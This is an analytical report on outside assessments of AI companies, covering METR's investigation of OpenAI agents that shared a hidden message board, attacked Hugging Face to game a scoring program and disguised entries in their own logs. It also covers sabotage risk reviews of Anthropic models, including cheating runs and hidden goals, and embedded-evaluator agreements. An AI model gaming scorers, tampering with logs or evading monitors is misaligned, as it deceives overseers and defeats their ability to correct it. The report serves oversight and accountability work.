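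OpenAI set the period of the investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. Six resemble questions METR had earlier proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of the test contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problems. Wijk and colleagues therefore could not say whether OpenAI had followed its Preparedness Framework, including the disputed safeguard for internal deployment.

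The investigators were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, because of problems with the data behind earlier drafts. The extra visits changed the report substantially. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, including some from the first set. In all, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the research model themselves or take data directly from OpenAI's systems. METR accepted no payment.

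The three investigators could not read all this themselves in six days, since many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). They gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free usage from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. Mother Jones quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, describing the output as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

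Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so the anecdotes it picked may be too charitable. They saw no case of Sol lying in its analysis, but weren't confident they would have caught one. Without AI help, they write, an investigation on this scale would have been impossible in the time they had. (Anthropic's August risk report also includes a review of its misalignment assessment by Claude.)

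OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. Their written reasoning suggests that they were trying mostly to learn how the scoring program worked so they could fool it, and less to steal the answers. The test itself was part of the cause. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets are impossible to break in the intended way, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

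At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent successfully disguised some of its actions. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious trials, apparently aimed at the automated scorer and not at human readers, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. An auditor who relies on a company's logs normally has to consider whether the company altered them, and may now have to consider whether the model did too.

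Wijk and colleagues tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and trying to find the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity there, although many of the transcripts had pieces missing. This check didn't depend on OpenAI's word that it had handed over everything. But the copy of the board also came from OpenAI, so the check could not reveal an agent missing from both the transcripts and the board. The agents also communicated through other channels, which the investigators believe carried a small minority of the traffic.

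OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. Readers have to trust that these edits didn't soften the substance, though the report's long account of its own weaknesses suggests that the researchers kept a fair amount of control.

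### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees can supply what documents leave out, such as whether anyone objected before a release. The investigators also relied on employees for interviews and for help understanding the data. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely staff can share such information.

OpenAI confirmed on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, the week before. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood. KJZZ has the fullest account of what each side says happened.

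Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he was told on his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and warned that the dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking openly.

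CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that a thorough investigation found all three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It also told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that each had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. METR declined to comment.

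The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an employee could share something sensitive with an evaluator in good faith and still break a company rule. OpenAI hasn't published the policies or the evidence that would show whether this happened. Companies need to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and they have good reasons not to publish personnel files. But the effect on other staff depends on what they believe, and employees who can't tell what they're allowed to share will probably say less to the next evaluator. OpenAI could reduce this effect without discussing the three cases by publishing rules on what staff may tell an approved evaluator.

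Contracts can discourage people from speaking out, whatever protection whistleblower law offers. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but says the company undermines it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars a person from criticising Meta.

### Why companies withhold information

The strongest reason for withholding test details is that they could help someone cause harm. A full description of a biological weapons test might teach a reader which steps are difficult and how a model helps with them. McCaslin and colleagues accept this, and recommend that companies leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that third party. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that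 several developers already give specific outside organisations many details of their evaluations. However, there is often no public statement of what those organisations saw.

Security is another reason for companies to withhold details, both of how they monitor their models and of how they protect model weights. A future model might read a published account of the monitoring in its training data. Publishing details of an incident could also expose flaws in other organisations' systems before they had time to fix them.

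Claims of commercial secrecy are harder for outsiders to assess, because a company has an interest in calling embarrassing facts commercially sensitive. OpenAI redacted part of Wijk and colleagues' account of how the research model was trained and used, citing intellectual property. The redacted information might have helped explain why the model behaved as it did, though that question was already outside the investigation's scope. Transcripts of a model's raw reasoning might also be valuable to competitors, who could use them to train their own models.

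Sometimes a company doesn't have the information, or would need a lot of resources to produce it. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the time of each agent's actions with the time and computing power available. During their second visit, the investigators worked out a fairly reliable way to approximate the times themselves. OpenAI may have been right about exact times, but the episode is a reason to ask what approximation would take fewer resources. Mother Jones reports that the terms of a later assessment by Apollo Research allow OpenAI to withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

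Early disclosures can also be wrong. OpenAI's understanding of what had happened kept changing while the investigators were on site. A company that publishes within days will probably have to correct itself, and may look evasive when it does. Dated updates are a good way to make these corrections, and OpenAI used them on its first statement about the attack.

Outsiders can judge these reasons only if the company says which one it is relying on and roughly what it left out. Wijk and colleagues, for example, describe the subject of the redacted passage on the research model and give OpenAI's reason for removing it.

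## Outside reviews of a company's own risk report

An outside organisation can check a company's claim that a model is safe by testing the model with its own tasks and methods, or by reviewing whether the evidence supports the conclusion of the company's written argument. METR used the first approach when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol. Between October 2025 and May 2026, it also published three reviews of arguments that Anthropic had written about its own models.

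Testing a model and reviewing a company's risk report require different access. Anyone who can run a model can test it, and METR lists its evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models as done without company involvement. It lists all three reviews of Anthropic's reports as partnerships, since much of the evidence behind such a report exists only inside the company. A review can cover things that a test of the model can't, such as whether the company's monitoring would catch a model that misbehaved, but the company chooses the question and supplies most of the evidence.

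### What the companies say outside assessments are for

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes approaches that the Forum's member firms use or have considered. These firms develop the AI models that outsiders would assess, so the document mainly shows what companies are willing to accept. The Forum presents it as current practice, not as a standard, and excludes audits and regulatory compliance.

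The Forum sorts assessments by whether their purpose is confirmation, robustness or supplementation. Assessors doing confirmation check the company's own work. They may rerun its tests, ask whether the tests measure what the company says they measure, or do a "holistic review", which traces the reasoning from the test results to the safety conclusion. Assessors testing robustness use their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. Assessors doing supplementation provide skills the company lacks, as when biosecurity specialists help design a test. Supplementation may improve the company's tests, but it isn't meant to check the company's claims.

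METR's three reviews of Anthropic are mostly holistic reviews. The Forum acknowledges that the results of such reviews vary with the reviewer's expertise and apply to a single point in time. It also acknowledges that reviewers work from documents describing how safeguards are supposed to operate, which may not be how they do operate.

The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biology classifiers affected all traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic listed the classifiers among its protections in its February 2026 risk report, while the gap was still open. METR did not review this part of the report. If it had, it could have found the argument sound and still missed the gap, because finding the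 gap required looking at the traffic.

The Forum also wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary". This protects trade secrets, but neither the company nor the assessor can always tell at the start what the assessor will need.

### The pilot review of October 2025

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developers' intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for obligations it might face later under its safety framework.

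METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR received the unredacted report, a draft review by another team at Anthropic, sample data from alignment tests (tests of whether a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend), and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. It also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's analysis would depend on. These included that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant ability, and that it had not penalised the model during training for writing down deceptive or otherwise misaligned reasoning. A model penalised for such reasoning might learn to hide it, which would falsely reassure anyone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning.

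Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the model's reasoning was negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had tried to mislead anyone, so it seems the company was wrong about how it had trained its own model.

To check the other answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could also contact other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method) used for each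 model. These estimates helped rule out a dramatic jump in ability between Opus 4 and an earlier model.

METR judged the redactions by whether the stated reasons for them were right, whether the redactions fairly balanced those reasons against the public's interest in transparency, and whether the hidden text mattered to any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified. The only ones that mattered to its own assessment covered the effective compute estimates and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added some details to the public version on how the two models differed and disclosed there that it had shared an effective compute estimate.

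METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might hide misaligned goals, or recognise a test, without ever reasoning about it in writing. METR calls an issue "significant" if it adds real uncertainty and "critical" if it would make METR reject the main conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor. METR found no critical issues in any of the three reviews.

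### Could a company game the review?

When METR published the pilot review, it warned that its practices at the time would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the process. The checklist episode illustrates this. If Anthropic had just repeated that the training pressure was negligible, METR would have had little evidence to contradict it. Employees who answer a call for volunteers on a company channel may not be the ones with complaints.

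METR had one easy defence against false answers. It asked Anthropic to let its employees read the checklist answers, so that a false answer would require everyone who knew better to keep quiet. But for its two reviews in 2026, METR lists no staff interviews among its evidence. The most useful discoveries in all three reviews came from what Anthropic told METR when asked. This speaks well of Anthropic, but it also means that the method works best on companies that answer candidly, which are the ones that least need outside review.

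A company can also remove a reviewer's objections by changing the report's wording. When the number of objections falls from one draft to the next, the company may have supplied better evidence or may only have claimed less. Either change improves the report without making the model safer. In 2026 METR began to publish separate reviews of the original and revised text. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the original, which shows what the company first thought was good enough.

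### The Opus 4.6 sabotage report

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a new sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, again concluding that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) in March. Anthropic had given METR the five redacted passages, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR accepted all five redactions. It thought that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside, and that the label on another should have mentioned operational security as well as public safety. It did not judge whether Anthropic should have published what it told METR privately, some of which was important. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR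 privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but had two major disagreements about the evidence, the first of which concerned the alignment tests. METR expected that Opus 4.6 could recognise many of Anthropic's artificial test scenarios, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the tests had not caught. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although its infrastructure and checks differed between the two models. METR therefore said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was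 very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such tests.

METR's second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, and METR doubted that this would reliably catch a dangerous new ability. METR wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

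Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues from its second review. Anthropic did not use its veto over this review either, but METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training between the two models.

### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic relied even more heavily on the same survey in the automated research section of its February 2026 risk report. METR found that section's conclusion inadequately supported. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research in key fields. The company used AI research, the field it knows best, as an early indicator for the others.

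Anthropic relied on a survey because its tests had become too easy. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set. On another it scored 0.613. A score below 0.6 would have led Anthropic to rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. So Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that helps a model carry out long tasks). It reported that none of them thought this was more than 50% likely.

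Five of them had first answered differently. Three had said it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One never directly gave a new answer. Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue in its review of the original report, and said the accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

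The follow-up could bias the result even if Anthropic counted correctly. Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied a high risk, so the number who thought the model met the threshold could fall but not rise. People may also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, found no reason to suspect strong pressure, and rated the issue minor. That rating seems lenient, since the follow-up reduced the number who thought the model met the threshold from five of 16 to zero.

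The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have given the same result as if they had all put it at 1%. A 40% chance of replacing entry-level researchers within three months would be poor support for a claim of very low risk. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

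The survey's wording also suggested which answer Anthropic expected. The title mentioned ASL-4, Anthropic's name for its next level of protections, and the first line described the survey as one of the company's main inputs on whether to rule that level in or out. The table with the crucial question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". An employee would therefore have known what was at stake for the company and read its expectation before answering. METR rated this a minor issue and asked for neutral wording.

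METR also considered the sample size a minor issue. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of staff and all had immediately said no, a rough calculation shows that as many as 17% of the staff could still have disagreed. Those people could be the ones who know best how to get good work out of the model, and a small survey might miss them.

A larger and better-worded survey would still depend on how well people can judge such things. After running randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, METR became sceptical that people accurately estimate AI's effect on their own work. The survey asked for something harder, a forecast of what a model could do with tools that didn't exist yet. Some of the respondents' experience was also with earlier checkpoints. Their estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Staff may have been doing different kinds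 of work, but such a wide range suggests that their estimates were imprecise.

METR's objections went beyond the survey. Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't fully automate research, but AI could speed up research dramatically without doing all of it. Models might run every experiment and analyse every result while people only chose the direction. In the same risk report, Anthropic quotes its recommendations for the industry, which cover models that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Its main argument therefore addressed only the first half of its own definition. For the second half, it used charts of how fast its models were improving to estimate, with "low confidence", that progress had been fairly steady.

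METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. It thought this was probably true, but said it lacked the expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity to investigate it deeply.

Anthropic privately gave METR further evidence, including details of how staff used the model and examples of its mistakes. METR found this meaningful but not enough. It expected Anthropic to correct the published report by disclosing that a respondent had never directly answered, and by describing the improvements to scaffolding as "modest", a word that appeared in the survey but not in the report. On that basis, METR removed one significant and one minor issue from its updated review. The corrections could not fix the survey itself, which Anthropic had already carried out.

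METR had no specific redactions to assess in this section of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had summarised the non-public evidence and left out the details, such as the full survey questions, and METR did not review whether this was appropriate. Unlike a redaction, a summary may not show readers that something is missing.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had considered only the evidence in the original report.

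This is a sensible way to judge a model already on sale, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to release one. METR published the review on 8 May, about three months after Opus 4.6 came out. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither the company's argument nor METR's review applied to it. For a new model, a reviewer would have to rely on the company's argument and whatever tests there was time to run.

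### One assessment of four companies

Eleven days later METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which started from a question METR had chosen rather than from a company's argument. The report covers the risk that AI agents working inside AI companies might act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at all four companies, and to non-public information such as how the companies used these models. The report was therefore partly a new test and partly a review of internal evidence.

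According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's summary, METR could read the models' written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could disclose. METR states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted in the public report.

METR organised its findings around whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which is a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. This is consistent with METR's March verdict that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because that verdict was about catastrophes, and a small group of agents running unnoticed for a while need not lead to one. The internal models may also have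 been more capable than Opus 4.6. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its own estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

An assessment of several companies can show whether a problem is common across the industry, which a review of one company's report can't do. But it covers only companies that agree to take part. METR assessed four, and none of them was among the three that failed the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral). Such an assessment also goes out of date quickly. METR's covered the four weeks to 16 March, and METR published it nine weeks later, in the same month that OpenAI's agents began to use unauthorised message boards during training.

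## Evaluators working inside the companies

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports depended on METR's questions and Anthropic's answers. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, can come across problems they would not have known to ask about. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

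In the survey of 16 Anthropic employees, for example, an evaluator with access to the company's chat system could have read any written follow-up conversations in full, instead of the summaries METR received, and might have found employees outside the sample who disagreed with the result. Informal conversation is useful for the same reason. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report from Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees "help you find your blind spots".

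Embedded evaluators may also learn about models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) points out that METR could date such models by when most Anthropic employees got access to them. A promise about internal use begins to matter on that date.

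Embedded evaluators may also get to choose their own questions. The Hugging Face investigators could not judge OpenAI's safeguards because the terms of their investigation excluded them. An embedded team that noticed a failing safeguard could investigate it, but only if its agreement allowed work beyond its original subject.

On 14 October 2026, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. For experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted by Mother Jones.

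Even with this access, a small team can't look at everything. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. He expects Anthropic's six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. They could hand some of the reading to AI agents, as the Hugging Face investigators did, but would then have the same trouble checking the agents' work.

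### Anthropic's three tiers

In the week of METR's proposal, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access, and described a three-tier system.

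Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact their reports, but the evaluators can publicly challenge the redactions. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, has similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly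 defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

CNA reports that METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News lists the same three as information that Anthropic can redact. Both may be true, but a limit on access is more serious than a limit on publication, because METR can't take account of evidence it never sees. Excluding privileged information could matter most after an incident, because if Anthropic's lawyers ran the internal investigation, some of the best evidence about what went wrong might be privileged.

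The lowest tier offers readers much less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic went a long time without noticing the gap in its biology classifiers, so many readers would want an outside review of that chapter, but SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish one. Anthropic let it publish a pilot review of the previous report, and says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the current review. That gives SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying the company, though it's reasonable to try out an evaluator before trusting it with more secrets. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is another early partner, and Anthropic is in discussions with several others, including Hugging Face.

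### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. California had just sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and what the state's attorney general described as dozens of other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI said assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needed. These could include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers.

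Apollo is to investigate whether models try to undermine the training or controls meant to keep them or their successors in line. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, again relaying TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI had already found something similar in GPT-5.6 Sol, which began during training to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the evaluators will examine whether training rewards such subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Their access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods.

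METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success at tasks). METR can sample checkpoints from the run, read transcripts and inspect the records of OpenAI's monitors. Within that run, it can set its own priorities and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the monitors. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the scope of the alignment assessment is "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

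Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, will review the tests OpenAI runs for problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model games the scoring of a task). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the terms in unusual detail.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It will use its tools to help monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs, mainly for the company's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz, the blogger also known as thezvi, says this looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't designed to tell the public whether the company keeps its promises.

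The table compares the three embedded arrangements whose terms are most detailed. It also includes METR's study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, which began before the company's embedded programme and had different rules.

| | METR, embedded at Anthropic | METR, research speed at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff | Six | OpenAI must approve each person |
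| Duration | From October 2026 | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Systems seen | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, with the exclusions above | Internal data on models, training and staff, but no direct use of unreleased models | Code, data, training runs and checkpoints relevant to the agreed claims | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
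| Access to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as to colleagues | About 15 interviews, without the most sensitive topics | Employees whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers whom OpenAI approves in advance |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | METR controlled its conclusions | Two reports; what employees say needs confirmation | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
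| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Any non-public information; METR could say whether its findings depended on it | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce can say if this affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious weakness in Transluce's agreement. If Transluce found another internal model behaving like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, it couldn't tell the public. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings and could act on them, but outsiders would have no way of knowing whether it did.

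Transluce has negotiated some useful protections. It can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the board committee. Apollo has similar rights to explain the conditions and limits of its work, a practice it calls "meta-transparency". These rights help readers distinguish questions the evaluators answered from those the company prevented them from investigating.

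### What employees can say, and what Apollo can repeat

Apollo can speak only to employees on OpenAI's approved list. If anyone else approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. But an employee who wants to tell an assessor about a problem that management has ignored would have to do so with management's knowledge.

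Apollo also can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose a researcher tells Apollo that a monitor failed for two weeks during a training run. Apollo can check the logs and, if they show the failure, report it, subject to redaction. If the logs are incomplete, Apollo must ask OpenAI to confirm what the researcher said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish the researcher's claim.

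There is a good case for this rule. Employees can be mistaken about what their company did, and an evaluator shouldn't present a casual remark as an established fact. An attestation also puts the company on record, so OpenAI can't blame one confused researcher if the statement turns out to be false.

The disadvantage is that OpenAI can infer from a request for attestation that somebody has talked. If only a few approved employees worked on the training run, it may be easy to guess who. After the October dismissals, staff may decide that talking isn't worth the risk. OpenAI could also decline to attest, and readers who learn only that it declined wouldn't know why. The claim could be false, OpenAI could be unable to establish the truth, or the truth could be embarrassing.

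### Did OpenAI keep Altman's pledge?

On 12 September, after Anthropic had promised to embed evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would do the same. The key phrase, as quoted by NPR, was "employee-like access". NPR, Mowshowitz and Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, all treat his statement as a commitment, and OpenAI doesn't dispute this in the reply NPR quotes. ETV Bharat describes him only as supporting the idea, which would not amount to a promise.

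The phrase doesn't specify which employee the evaluators should resemble, and no employee at a large company can see everything. It most sensibly means an employee who does similar safety work. METR used this comparison in its October proposal, and the access Anthropic gave METR was close to it. Such an employee could normally read internal messages and ask a colleague about a problem without getting permission first.

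By this standard, the November agreements fall well short. Transluce states outright that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Apollo can talk only to approved staff about agreed subjects, and OpenAI's own footnote concedes that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Von Arx says that none of the four organisations can use OpenAI's internal Slack, the company's messaging system, and that only two seem able to talk to employees at all. (Mother Jones describes some access to approved researchers for Transluce as well as Apollo, so the exact number depends partly on what counts.)

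Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, responds that the company is giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". This is a fair point, since raw reasoning and training checkpoints are more useful to an evaluator than most of what an ordinary employee sees. But Altman's phrase implies access that is broad as well as deep. An assessor who knows one training run in detail may still not hear that a colleague has found a problem in another.

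OpenAI also told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". The lack of standards is a good reason to start with a pilot. But it is a weak excuse for not meeting this particular promise, because Altman chose a comparison with OpenAI's own employees, whose access the company already knows, and Anthropic had announced similar terms a month earlier. Anthropic gives such access to only one evaluator, so OpenAI could probably match it by widening its agreement with METR, even if it kept the other three narrow.

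When OpenAI announced the agreements in November, it had therefore not delivered what Altman promised. It's less clear that it had broken the promise, because none of these critics points to a missed deadline, and OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase. Korbak thinks the company wants to "quietly walk back" an "awkward overpromise". Mowshowitz finds it telling that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge, though he hopes the pilot will lead to something closer to it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. If the assessors still can't read internal messages or talk freely to staff in that assessment, OpenAI will find it much harder to defend the limits as a first step.

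### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how fast AI research is accelerating at Anthropic, published on 5 November, shows what evaluators can learn from inside a company and how little of it they may be able to share. METR asked whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of the increase was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it from speeding up further. The answers bear directly on Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which concerns a doubling in the pace of progress.

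METR worked from Anthropic's records and did not ask to use the unreleased models itself. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included benchmark scores for internal models, the efficiency of training methods, headcount, spending on AI agents, surveys of staff and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. Two of Anthropic's most knowledgeable researchers on the subject met with METR frequently and helped with data and analysis. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share.

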